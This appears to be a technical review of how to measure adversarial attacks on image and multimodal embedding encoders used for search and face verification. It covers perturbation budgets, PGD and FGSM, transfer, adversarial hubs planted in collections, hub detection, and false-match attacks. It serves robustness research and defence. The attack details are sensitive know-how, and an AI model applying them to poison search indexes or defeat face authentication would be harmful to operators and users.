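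Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, measured the effect on text search using mean reciprocal rank, the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first relevant result. For one reranking model, which scores each query and document together, the order of tied items alone could change this metric by 38 points out of 100. For the two embedding models they tested, it could change the metric by 2.2 and 4.6 points. Converting the embeddings to 32-bit numbers before computing the similarities removed this variation for both embedding models and reduced the reranker's range to 1.2 points.

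Breaking ties by file order inflated the low-precision scores of every model, probably because the datasets tended to list relevant documents first. In an attack test, a tie that breaks differently before and after the attack looks like a changed neighbour. The tester should compute the final similarities in 32 bits and break any remaining ties by a fixed identifier. Exact duplicates in the collection tie at any precision, so it makes sense to treat them as one item.

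Yang and colleagues also note that a low-precision model can produce different vectors for the same input when the batch size changes. The clean and perturbed runs should therefore use the same batch size.

### Why one budget is not enough

Suppose a tester measures, in units of 1/255, the smallest budget that changes the top item for each of five queries on two encoders.

| Encoder | Smallest successful budgets | Changed at 2/255 | Changed at 6/255 | Median |
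|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 | 60% | 60% | 1/255 |
| B | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5 | 0% | 100% | 5/255 |

It would be accurate to report that B is perfectly robust after testing only at 2/255, or that A is the better encoder after testing only at 6/255, as long as each conclusion is limited to the budget tested.

The ranking of real models can also change with the attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked image classifiers built to resist attacks. Changing the budget moved 17 of the CIFAR-10 models by at least five places under the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two under L-infinity. Dong and colleagues found in 2019 that the order of two defences could depend on the budget or the number of attack iterations. These studies tested classifiers, but a search system's curves could cross in the same way.

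A single budget can also be too large to show differences between encoders. When Croce and colleagues attacked an undefended CLIP encoder at 4/255, its agreement with human choices fell to 0.0%. Another encoder that reached zero at 1/255 would have the same score at 4/255, though it would be much easier to attack.

### Reporting the whole curve

Let rᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the decision for query i. The change rate at budget ε is then

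C(ε) = (number of queries with rᵢ ≤ ε) / N

Plotting C(ε) against ε shows how changed decisions increase with the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues instead plot the share of inputs still classified correctly, so their curves fall as the budget grows.

Some attacks search directly for the smallest successful perturbation, so one run per query is enough for every point on the curve. PGD uses a fixed budget, and for attacks of that kind Dong and colleagues run a binary search over the budget for each input. A search over the range from 0 to 16/255 might start at 8/255, then move to 4/255 if the attack succeeds or 12/255 if it fails. Four tests narrow the smallest successful budget to an interval of 1/255.

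PGD sometimes succeeds at 4/255 and fails at 8/255, even though the larger budget allows the perturbation it found at 4/255. For each query, the tester should record the size of the smallest successful perturbation from any run and count the decision as changed at every budget at least that large. The measured change rate then can't fall as ε increases. It is still only a lower bound on the true rate at each budget, since a better attack might find smaller perturbations.

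The median of rᵢ, the budget at which half of the decisions have changed, is a useful single number. It has to include queries where the attack failed. If the attack changes 400 of 1,000 decisions within 4/255, the median over those 400 might be 2/255, but the median over all 1,000 is above 4/255, and that is the result to report. A mean needs a value for every query, so it is usable only when the attack eventually succeeds on all of them.

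*RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, also argues that other benchmarks set their budgets arbitrarily, and proposes a measure called half-distortion instead. Scionis and colleagues' alternative compares each model's curve with the best robustness that any tested model achieved at each budget, and ranks models by the gap. This uses the whole curve, but adding a new model can change the scores of the others. The median doesn't have this problem, but it would still rank B ahead of A in the example above, without showing that A does better at 6/255. A report should therefore show the curve alongside the median.

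### The worst case for each query

A tester can combine several objectives and random starts query by query, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. If rᵢₐ is the smallest successful perturbation that run a found for query i, then

rᵢ = minₐ rᵢₐ

Scionis and colleagues use this rule to combine a pool of attacks, and Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing results per input. The separate totals aren't enough to work out the combined count. If a push-away attack changes 610 decisions out of 1,000 and a margin attack changes 680, together they may have changed anywhere from 680 to all 1,000.

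The runs must share a definition of success. One attack may aim to replace the top item and another to bring a particular product into first place, even if both perturb the query. Zhou and colleagues convert the results of nine attacks with different goals to scores from 0 to 100 and average them. The average is a reasonable summary of resistance to varied attacks, but it can hide a complete failure, since eight scores of 100 and one of 0 average about 89.

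The rate also depends on which software ran the attack. Cinà and colleagues compared implementations of Auto-PGD by how closely each one's curve matched the best result from all the attacks they tested. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version scored 90.9%, while the ART library's scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Reporting only that the attack was Auto-PGD is therefore not enough to reproduce a result or judge how strong the attack was.

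### What a reported rate must state

The example column describes an imaginary test with the counts used above.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Queries and how the tester chose them | 1,000 photographs of different products, drawn at random |
| The decision, the numerator and the denominator | Label of the nearest neighbour changed for 720 of all 1,000 queries |
| Clean performance | 800 of 1,000 labels correct |
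| All label counts, if true labels exist | 200 stayed right, 600 became wrong, 30 became right, 90 changed to another wrong label, 80 stayed wrong |
| Sampling uncertainty | 72%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 69.1% to 74.7% |
| Encoder and preprocessing | Model name and version, resizing method, normalisation |
| Collection and search | 50,000 photographs, exact cosine search in 32 bits, k = 1 both times |
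| Copies and ties | Query's own copy removed by identifier, ties broken by lowest identifier |
| What the attacker changes and knows | Query image only, with access to the encoder's gradients |
| Norm, budget, pixel scale and resolution | L-infinity, 4/255 on a 0 to 1 scale, applied to the uploaded 224 by 224 image |
| Attack settings | Push-away and margin objectives, PGD with 100 steps of 1/255, ten random starts each, library and version |
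| How the runs were combined | A query counts as changed if any of its 20 runs changed the label |
| Where the tester counted the change | On the image after saving it as a PNG and reloading it |
| Controls | Labels changed for 0 queries on resubmission and 12 under random changes of ±4/255 |
| Other budgets | Curve from 1/255 to 16/255, with a median smallest successful budget of 3/255 over all 1,000 queries |

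## What was measured when the query image was perturbed

Recent tests of image search under attack seem to disagree. In a 2025 test of CLIP, changing each pixel value by at most two steps out of 255 kept the correct caption out of first place for more than 99% of query images. In an August 2026 study, PGD with a stated budget of 20 barely affected OpenCLIP's results on ImageNet. OpenCLIP had not been trained to resist attacks, so the difference in results probably comes from how the researchers ran and scored the attacks.

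### Searching for captions with CLIP

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, used CLIP ViT-B/16 to find captions for photographs from COCO and Flickr30K. (They are a different group from De Silva and colleagues, who ran the 2026 study.) The 2025 attack perturbed each query image over 250 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, and clipped the perturbation to an L-infinity budget of 2/255 after every step.

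The attack used two objectives, separately and together. One pushes the image's vector away from its clean position. The other minimizes the overlap between the encoder's attention weights for the perturbed image and those for the clean image. Neither uses the captions. The table compares them with SGA and Co-Attack, two earlier attacks that were designed for image-caption pairs but here perturb only the image. It gives the share of query images for which CLIP returned no correct caption in first place, and the share for which it returned none in the top ten.

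| Attack | COCO, first place | COCO, top ten | Flickr30K, first place | Flickr30K, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-away | 99.81% | 99.29% | 99.26% | 97.36% |
| Attention | 97.10% | 91.33% | 89.82% | 74.80% |
| Push-away and attention | 99.81% | 99.29% | 99.14% | 97.66% |
| SGA | 97.30% | 91.17% | 94.11% | 83.64% |
| Co-Attack | 94.93% | 86.52% | 87.73% | 72.05% |

For more than 97% of the images, every correct caption dropped out of the first ten results. This rules out the harmless explanation that the attack only swapped results with nearly equal scores. The attention objective adds almost nothing to this rate, so a tester who only wants to know whether search fails can use the simpler push-away attack.

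Silva and colleagues do not report recall on clean images, and their definition of success seems to include images whose captions CLIP already missed. That would matter for a success rate of 60%, but it makes little difference here because the push-away attack left a correct caption in first place for fewer than 1% of images, whichever ones they counted.

Anyone repeating the test should check the sign of the objective. The published formulas minimise a loss that includes the distance between the clean and perturbed vectors, which would keep the two close together. The results show that the vector moved, so the code presumably maximises that distance.

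A separate test compared one-step and iterative attacks on zero-shot labelling of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 8/255. FGSM reduced accuracy to 6.7% for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 10.2% for ViT-B/32. The Basic Iterative Method, which is nearly the same as PGD, reduced both to 0%. The push-away attack left 0.1%, although it used no class names. At this budget, FGSM is enough to show that the encoder is fragile, but the accuracy remaining after FGSM is not evidence that some images are safe.

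### How much survives on another encoder

Those results assume that the attacker has the target's gradients. Silva and colleagues also computed perturbations on CLIP ViT-B/16 and tried them on three other models, using Flickr30K. Two of these, ALBEF and TCL, are separately trained image-and-text models. The third is a version of CLIP whose image encoder is ResNet101, a convolutional network rather than a transformer.

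| Encoder under test | Push-away, first place | Push-away, top ten | SGA on image and text, first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (source of the gradients) | 99.26% | 97.36% | 99.14% |
| CLIP ResNet101 | 6.64% | 0.82% | 11.24% |
| TCL | 5.63% | 0.10% | 6.43% |
| ALBEF | 2.92% | 0.20% | 3.86% |

When transferred to the target models, the push-away attack kept only 3% to 7% of its white-box rate. The top-ten figures are even lower, so most of the successful transfers moved the correct caption only a few places. If the counts include captions that the target models missed before the attack, the real effect is smaller still.

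SGA transferred best, keeping about 11% of its white-box rate on the other CLIP encoder. Silva and colleagues attributed this largely to the fact that SGA can alter the text as well as the image. But SGA also computes its perturbation over several altered versions of the image, which is meant to improve transfer, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

These low rates do not make a closed encoder safe. A larger budget may transfer better, and an attacker who can send queries to the target can estimate its gradients. The rates also do not apply when two systems share an encoder. Perturbations computed on CLIP ViT-L at 8/255 lowered the CIDEr score of BLIP-2, a captioning system built on that type of encoder, from 1.29 to 0.19 under the push-away attack and to 0.07 when the attack also disturbed attention. CIDEr measures agreement with human captions. Pulfer and colleagues similarly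 found that the copy of DINOv2 fine-tuned with only small added matrices remained highly vulnerable to perturbations made on the public model.

A search operator therefore needs to know how closely its encoder is related to one that anybody can download. If it uses a public encoder unchanged, an attacker effectively has white-box access, even if the search service reveals nothing.

### The baseline in the OpenCLIP and Titan study

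De Silva and colleagues tested 48 ways of altering an image, including rotation, blur, FGSM and PGD. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 30,000 ImageNet images and about 20,000 images from March Networks, a surveillance company that funded the work. Both encoders, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and Titan, produce vectors of 1,024 numbers.

For each technique, they put the originals and one altered copy of each into the same collection. Each search returned as many images as the query's category contained, including both originals and altered copies. They counted every returned image from another category as a failure. This is much harder for an encoder than finding one good match, because a perfect score requires every image in the category to rank ahead of all other images.

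It is unclear whether they perturbed the query images or the indexed images. Their formal definition of a failure uses the altered image as the query, but their description of the experiment uses the original photographs. If the originals were the queries, the experiment tested perturbations to the index, and the test would be mild because unaltered copies of every image would still be in the collection.

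The altered runs returned twice as many images as the baseline runs, which contained only originals. De Silva and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw failure counts and use odds ratios instead. The odds of failure are the number of wrong results divided by the number of right ones, and the odds ratio is the odds for an altered run divided by the odds for the baseline. A value above 1 should mean the alteration made failures more likely.

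PCA jitter, one of the mildest alterations, provides a check on this. It shifts an image's colours so slightly that the OpenCLIP vectors before and after have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.999. Adding these near-copies to the collection and doubling the length of the results should double the number of wrong results, leaving an odds ratio of 1.

| OpenCLIP result | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | March Networks |
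|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results in the baseline | 584.9 | 246.5 | 215.3 |
| Wrong results with near-copies | 571.7 | 265.4 | 430.6 |
| Odds ratio for near-copies | 0.272 | 0.147 | 1.000 |

The count exactly doubles on the March Networks images but hardly changes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The unequal lists can't fully explain the ratios below 1, as De Silva and colleagues suggest, because the March Networks lists were unequal in the same way. Something else must have differed between the baseline and altered runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For those two datasets, the near-copies are a better reference than the baseline, and an odds ratio of 0.2 on ImageNet means more failures than an almost unchanged image causes.

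De Silva and colleagues recommend comparing techniques by the order of their odds ratios, which mostly avoids the problem but doesn't work for five techniques that blend or paste image regions: MixGen, Robust MixGen, RICAP, KeepAugment and IPMix. With OpenCLIP on the March Networks images, these gave between 213 and 216 wrong results, almost the same as the baseline and half as many as the near-copies. They also gave roughly half as many on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mixing images is unlikely to make search twice as accurate as leaving them nearly unchanged. A simpler explanation is that these five runs returned lists as short as the baseline's, and the analysis treated them as full-length.

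Some of the CIFAR-10 alterations may not have reached the encoder. For both encoders, the embeddings of shifted images had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with those of the originals, compared with 0.91 for Titan and 0.87 for OpenCLIP at the same setting on ImageNet. The brightness change shows the same pattern. A tester can catch this kind of error by looking at a few of the saved images before running the search.

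### Does a larger displacement mean more failures?

De Silva and colleagues found no relation across the techniques between how far an alteration moved the vector, measured as one minus the cosine, and how often retrieval failed. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was −0.03, with a p-value of 0.84. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the techniques in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated.

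The five mixing techniques weaken this finding. They moved the vectors a long way but had the lowest failure counts, which pulls the correlation towards zero. De Silva and colleagues note that all five displaced the vectors without a matching rise in failures. Recomputing the correlation from the published ImageNet figures for OpenCLIP gives about 0.37 for all 48 techniques and about 0.77 without those five. This covers only one encoder and one dataset, so it doesn't replace the pooled figure, but it suggests that larger displacements usually did cause more failures.

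The number of failures also depended on more than how far the embedding moved. Neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, and DIAGen, which generates a variation with a diffusion model, both left an average cosine of about 0.59 with the original on ImageNet. Out of 600 results, OpenCLIP returned 265 wrong ones for near-copies, 290 after DIAGen (25 more) and 336 after style transfer (71 more).

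The earlier geometric argument, that a small turn towards a rival can matter more than a large turn away from it, does not depend on this study. These correlations compare averages for whole techniques, so they don't show whether the queries that moved furthest were the ones that failed. A tester would need to know that before using displacement as a warning sign.

Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.67 with failures. It measures how unusual a vector is within a set of vectors, giving more weight to differences in directions where the set normally varies little:

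D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the set's average vector and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. De Silva and colleagues suggest that this weighting is why it works better than plain displacement.

The covariance estimate may be unreliable, however, because inverting a covariance matrix for 1,024 coordinates requires more than 1,024 vectors, and each ImageNet category had only 600, including the altered ones. If Σ was estimated separately for each category and a pseudo-inverse was used, as is usual in such cases, nearly every vector would lie at a distance of about √600 ≈ 24.5, regardless of its position. Most of the ImageNet averages are between 22 and 24. Before relying on this measure, a tester should estimate Σ from many more clean images and compute the distances for images left out of the estimate.

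### Why FGSM scored above PGD

FGSM caused more failures than PGD on all three datasets, although PGD should do at least as well under the same budget. The table gives the average number of wrong results per search with OpenCLIP. The March Networks lists vary in length, and the published counts and odds ratios imply an average length of about 480 results.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10, of 2,000 results | ImageNet, of 600 results | March Networks, of about 480 results |
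|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 571.7 | 265.4 | 430.6 |
| PGD | 781.5 | 266.4 | 435.5 |
| FGSM | 845.4 | 281.4 | 436.8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 730.2 | 281.7 | 436.3 |
| Simulated weather | 1,131.5 | 314.5 | 438.4 |

On the March Networks images, the two attacks differ by little more than one result in 480. About 90% of the results were already wrong with near-copies, so no alteration could make the search much worse. For Titan, the failure rates under the two attacks differ by less than one percentage point, although the odds ratios are 1.277 for FGSM and 1.198 for PGD.

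The ImageNet results are harder to dismiss. PGD added only one wrong result in 600, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 5% of the pixels black or white at random, did more damage. The noise isn't a fair control, because it changes the affected pixels by far more than the attacks' budget probably allows, but an attack that uses the encoder's gradients should still have had a larger effect.

The published settings give ε = 20 for both attacks, with no unit or norm, and omit PGD's step size, number of steps and objective. If ε was 20/255 in the L-infinity norm, it was ten times the value Silva and colleagues used to make CLIP fail on almost every query.

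PGD probably used only part of that budget. On ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between the original and perturbed OpenCLIP vectors was 0.943 for PGD and 0.835 for FGSM. An automated judge also rated the PGD images as more realistic, at 10.3 out of 18 compared with 7.9 for FGSM. Too few PGD steps, or steps that were too small, would explain both differences, so the ranking is better evidence of an unfinished PGD run than of a real advantage for FGSM. A poor objective could also have weakened both attacks.

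On ImageNet, the 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios are 0.1666 to 0.1673 for FGSM and 0.1472 to 0.1479 for PGD. The statistical model allows for differences between categories, but it treats the 600 results of one search as independent observations when they all depend on the same query vector, so the intervals are too narrow. Even correctly calculated intervals could not be used to detect a badly tuned attack.

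### Estimated gradients for Titan

Because Titan is closed, De Silva and colleagues estimated its gradients with zeroth-order optimisation. The basic method raises one input value slightly, then lowers it, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two outputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a full gradient takes 6,144 calls to the model. One gradient for each of the 10,000 images would take about 61 million calls, and PGD would need that many at every step. Practical versions therefore estimate only part of the gradient at a time. The study does not report the number of calls.

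An encoder can look much more robust than it is if an attack only estimates its gradients. In the zero-shot test by Silva and colleagues, NES and SPSA, which estimate gradients from the encoder's outputs, left CLIP ViT-B/16 with 42.8% and 43.5% accuracy. Iterative attacks that used the true gradients reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

The attack on Titan had less information than the attack on OpenCLIP, which undermines any comparison of the two under attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD produced 648 wrong results in 2,000 for Titan and 782 for OpenCLIP. Titan may be more robust, but the difference in information could also explain its lower count. The ordinary alterations allow a fairer comparison because both encoders received the same images.

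### What can be compared

The table shows the main results. The CLIP figures come from Silva and colleagues, and the OpenCLIP and Titan figures from De Silva and colleagues, with near-copies as the no-attack baseline.

| Encoder and data | Attack and objective | Budget | Steps | What the score counts | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, COCO | Adam, push-away | L-infinity, 2/255 | 250 | Queries with a correct caption first | Not reported | 0.19% |
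| CLIP ViT-B/16, Flickr30K | Adam, push-away | L-infinity, 2/255 | 250 | Queries with a correct caption first | Not reported | 0.74% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet | FGSM, using class names | L-infinity, 8/255 | 1 | Correct zero-shot labels | Not reported | 6.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, objective not stated | 20, no unit | 1 | Results from the right category | 71.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, CIFAR-10 | PGD, objective not stated | 20, no unit | Not stated | Results from the right category | 71.4% | 60.9% |
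| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, ImageNet | FGSM, objective not stated | 20, no unit | 1 | Results from the right category | 55.8% | 53.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, ImageNet | PGD, objective not stated | 20, no unit | Not stated | Results from the right category | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, March Networks | FGSM, objective not stated | 20, no unit | 1 | Results from the right category | About 10% | About 8% |
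| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, March Networks | PGD, objective not stated | 20, no unit | Not stated | Results from the right category | About 10% | About 9% |
| Titan, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, estimated gradients | 20, no unit | 1 | Results from the right category | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Titan, CIFAR-10 | PGD, estimated gradients | 20, no unit | Not stated | Results from the right category | 73.2% | 67.6% |

Comparisons within the caption test are sound because the attacks used the same encoder, images and budget. They support the conclusions that pushing the vector away is enough to break the search and that most of the effect disappears on a different encoder. In the OpenCLIP and Titan study, the order of the ordinary alterations is informative if the five mixing techniques are excluded.

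The percentages from the two studies can't be compared directly, because one measures how often the correct caption ranks first and the other measures what share of hundreds of results come from the right category. An attack could replace the top result of every query and hardly change that share. Neither study reports a neighbour-change rate for image-to-image search.

Çağatan and colleagues used FGSM and PGD to attack encoders from nine families trained without labels, including DINO, SimCLR and MAE. They measured performance on classification, segmentation and object detection, but not search. For classification, they mostly kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear layer on top, so the results may not carry over to search.

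They also caution against reading their comparison as a ranking of training methods. DINOv2 was trained on more than 140 million images, far more than the other encoders, and its smaller versions were trained to imitate the largest one. MAE did poorly with a linear layer alone, so its developers partly fine-tuned it.

Across studies, standard encoders fail under well-run white-box attacks with small budgets. CLIP failed in the caption test at 2/255, Croce and colleagues found that its similarity judgments failed at 4/255, and Pulfer and colleagues found the same weakness in image retrieval with DINOv2. To rank these encoders, though, a tester would have to run the same attack on each at budgets well below 2/255, where some decisions remain unchanged.

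## What changes when stored items are perturbed or a threshold decides

The caption test on CLIP had a 99% failure rate, but it perturbed query images, which doesn't change other users' results. A single perturbed item in the collection can affect thousands of searches. The rate measured for one of these attacks doesn't predict the rate for the other, because the two have to satisfy different geometric conditions. Threshold systems require a third condition, since the attack only has to move a similarity score across the threshold, not make one item outrank another.

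### When the stored item moves

In the earlier example, the query z is at 0 degrees, its nearest neighbour a is at 20 and the rival b is at −30. A query-side attacker makes b win by turning z just over 5 degrees. An index-side attacker leaves z and a in place and moves b to a new position b̃, which ranks first if

z · b̃ > z · a

The index-side attacker has to turn the rival 10 degrees to bring it within 20 degrees of the query. For a single query in this example, that is twice as far as a query-side attacker has to move a vector.

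To win a whole set of queries Q, the attacker needs

q · b̃ > s(q) for every q in Q

where s(q) is the similarity between q and its current nearest neighbour. Each query is the centre of a circle that reaches out to that neighbour, and b̃ must lie inside all the circles at once. Adding a query can only shrink the region they share, and sometimes they share none. If a second query is at 90 degrees and its nearest neighbour is at 100, b̃ would have to be within 20 degrees of 0 and within 10 degrees of 90. No perturbation can do that, however large the budget. This is a proof about winning every query, though, and a spammer may be content with most of them.

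A circle's radius depends on how similar the query is to its best match in the collection. The radius is 26 degrees if the best match has a cosine of 0.9 and 73 degrees if it has a cosine of 0.3, and circles that wide overlap much more easily. Adding ordinary items to the collection can shrink the circles but can't widen them, so the number of queries for which a given perturbed item ranks first can only fall or stay the same.

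### Raising one item for several queries

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in 2020 with small image encoders. They perturbed a stored item to raise its rank for 1, 2, 5 or 10 randomly chosen queries at once, using PGD with 10 to 30 steps starting from the clean image. The table gives the item's mean rank after the attack as a percentage of the collection, where 0% is the top; before the attack it was 50%. The budgets limit the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

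| Dataset | Budget | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 44.6% | 45.4% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 33.4% | 37.3% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12.7% | 17.4% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.1% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.03 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
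| Stanford Online Products | 0.06 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

In every row, the attack was weaker with ten queries than with one. The product photographs were far easier to move than the digits, but a mean rank of 1.5% is still only about 900th place in a collection of 60,000.

Lowering an item's rank was barely harder with more queries. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Zhou and colleagues pushed items from the top 2.1% of the ranking down to 93.9% for one query and 92.9% for ten. They chose the queries from the 1% closest to the item, so a single shift moved it away from all of them. The difficulty of an index-side attack seems to depend more on how widely the queries are spread than on how many there are.

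An attacker may not need a new perturbation for every item. For each target query, a single perturbation computed on a sample of digits raised other digits to a mean rank of 18.5%. Perturbations made separately for each digit raised them further, to 2.1%.

### One image that wins thousands of searches

In a high-dimensional space, some stored vectors turn up among the nearest neighbours of very many queries by accident. These are called hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed how to make one deliberately. They average the vectors of some sample queries, after scaling each to length one,

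c = (1/n) Σ q/‖q‖

and then use PGD to raise the cosine between the perturbed item's vector and c. For vectors of length one, this is the same as raising the item's average similarity to the sample queries. The attack doesn't need to know what else is in the collection.

Their main test searched 5,000 MS COCO photographs with 25,000 captions. For each hub, they took a random photograph, computed c from 100 random captions, and ran 1,000 PGD steps with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They repeated this 100 times, adding one hub to the collection at a time. One of the encoders, ImageBind, places images, text, audio and other kinds of data in the same space.

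| Encoder | Correct image first, no hub | Correct image first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

With ImageBind, a single perturbed image ranked first for about 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub. Recall@10, the share of captions with the correct image in the top ten, fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub pushes every other result down by just one place. A tester who measured only recall@10 would therefore have barely noticed the attack.

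This is possible because of the wide circles described above. In ImageBind, the average cosine between a photograph and its own caption is only 0.311. The centre of the captions has an average cosine of 0.454 with individual captions, and the hub, an image perturbed towards that centre, reached 0.392, so it is closer to a typical caption than the right photograph is.

When the queries are also images, the correct matches are closer to them, so the hub is less likely to outrank those matches. Zhang and colleagues searched a collection of 200 bird photographs, one per species, using other photographs of the same species as queries. On OpenCLIP ViT, the hub came first for only 4.1% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 90.7%. Ten results are 5% of this collection, so the 90.7% figure would probably be much lower in a large one.

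With ImageBind, the share of queries for which the hub came first fell to 62.8% at a budget of 8/255. There are no results for budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, at which query-side attacks already succeed. The 85% also depends on what the attacker knows. When Zhang and colleagues computed c from video captions instead of MS COCO captions, the hub came first for 35.8% of the MS COCO queries. With captions of bird photographs, it came first for 4.8%.

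Knowledge of the encoder matters even more. Zhang and colleagues computed hubs on three of the four encoders and tested them on the fourth. The hubs came first for about 76% of captions on ImageBind and OpenCLIP ViT, whose image encoders are closely related, but for 0.2% or less on the other two. A random search without gradients, using up to 100,000 calls to the target encoder, produced hubs that came first for at most 5.0% of captions. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company, using only a public OpenCLIP encoder. The hub came first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%.

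### Correcting for hubs and finding them

Search engineers already had corrections for natural hubs. Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, which keeps a bank of typical queries and marks down items that are similar to many of them. An item with similarity s to the current query gets the score

exp(βs) / Σⱼ exp(βpⱼ)

where the pⱼ are the item's highest similarities to queries in the bank and β sets the strength of the correction. A universal hub has many high pⱼ, so its score collapses. On ImageBind, the correction cut the hub's share of first places from 85.1% to 0%, and the correct image came first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more than before the attack.

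The correction worked poorly against hubs aimed at one topic. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 clusters and made hubs for individual clusters. Without the correction, such a hub ranked first for all the captions in its cluster and 8.6% of captions overall, and with the correction it still ranked first for 95.3% of its cluster. A bank of general queries contains few queries on any one topic, so the hub doesn't look unusual.

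The 100% figure may be inflated, because the captions that defined the centre seem to be the ones used for testing. In a separate test that avoids this problem, hubs made from video captions on a topic ranked first for 91.1% of the MS COCO captions on the same topic.

The correction also has to cover new items, because a hub uploaded in the morning works all day if the operator updates the similarities only once a night. A faster version of the correction, which uses a smaller part of the query bank, left the universal hub in the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full version. The attacker had not tried to evade either version.

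Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, instead search the collection for hubs. Their open-source scanner runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher ranks. It then measures how far each count lies above the median. It also raises the score of items that appear for many unrelated groups of queries.

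They planted ten hubs in collections of about 5,000 images. On both image datasets, nine of the ten highest-scoring items were hubs, so checking the top 0.2% of the collection would have found 90% of the hubs. Checking the top 0.4% would have found all ten, along with ten harmless items.

These hubs may have been easier to detect than hubs from a real attack. Habler and colleagues optimised the stored vectors directly, with no corresponding image and no pixel budget. An attacker who has to upload a natural-looking photograph would usually get a less extreme vector, which would win fewer searches but also be harder to detect. The hubs also weren't designed to evade the scanner, and Habler and colleagues list attackers who adapt to it as an open problem.

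The choice of sample queries also matters. In the tests, the scanner used stored items and cluster centres as queries. In a text-to-image system, captions and images occupy different regions of the space, so a scan should include real captions among its queries, which the scanner allows.

This method can also miss topic-specific hubs. When 15 harmless universal hubs were present alongside ten topic-specific ones, a general scan put none of the topic-specific hubs among its ten highest scores. A scan limited to queries on the target topic found all ten, so an operator would need to scan each topic separately.

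To estimate the workload on a large collection, Habler and colleagues scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs. About 99.9% of the passages scored below 5, while hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. That gap is encouraging, but the scores come from different collections. Reviewing even the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 passages.

### Two errors at a threshold

A threshold system accepts two items as a match if their similarity s is at least τ, regardless of what else is in the collection. It can make a false match, accepting two different items, or a false non-match, rejecting two that belong together. An attacker trying to unlock another person's account wants a false match, while one trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter wants a false non-match. Raising τ makes the first attack harder and the second easier, so a tester should report the false match and false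 non-match rates separately.

In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) measured both on a public face encoder. The test used 200 pairs of photographs of the same person and 200 pairs of different people, all of which the system had classified correctly before the attacks. The attacks used the encoder's gradients to alter one photograph in each pair. PGD took seven steps, each a seventh of the budget. The thesis states budgets on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the usual scale, so the table also gives the converted values.

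| Budget | In units of 1/255 | FGSM, false match | PGD, false match | FGSM, false non-match | PGD, false non-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.26 | 10.5% | 11.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.004 | 0.51 | 29.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.006 | 0.77 | 43.5% | 55.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.008 | 1.02 | 62.5% | 72.0% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| 0.010 | 1.28 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 39.5% | 49.5% |

Changing pixel values by little more than one level out of 255 made the system accept most of the wrong faces. The smallest budget is about a quarter of a level, so saving the picture in 8 bits would erase that perturbation. The PGD rates are probably too low, because the attack's seven steps reach the edge of the budget only if a pixel value moves in the same direction every time.

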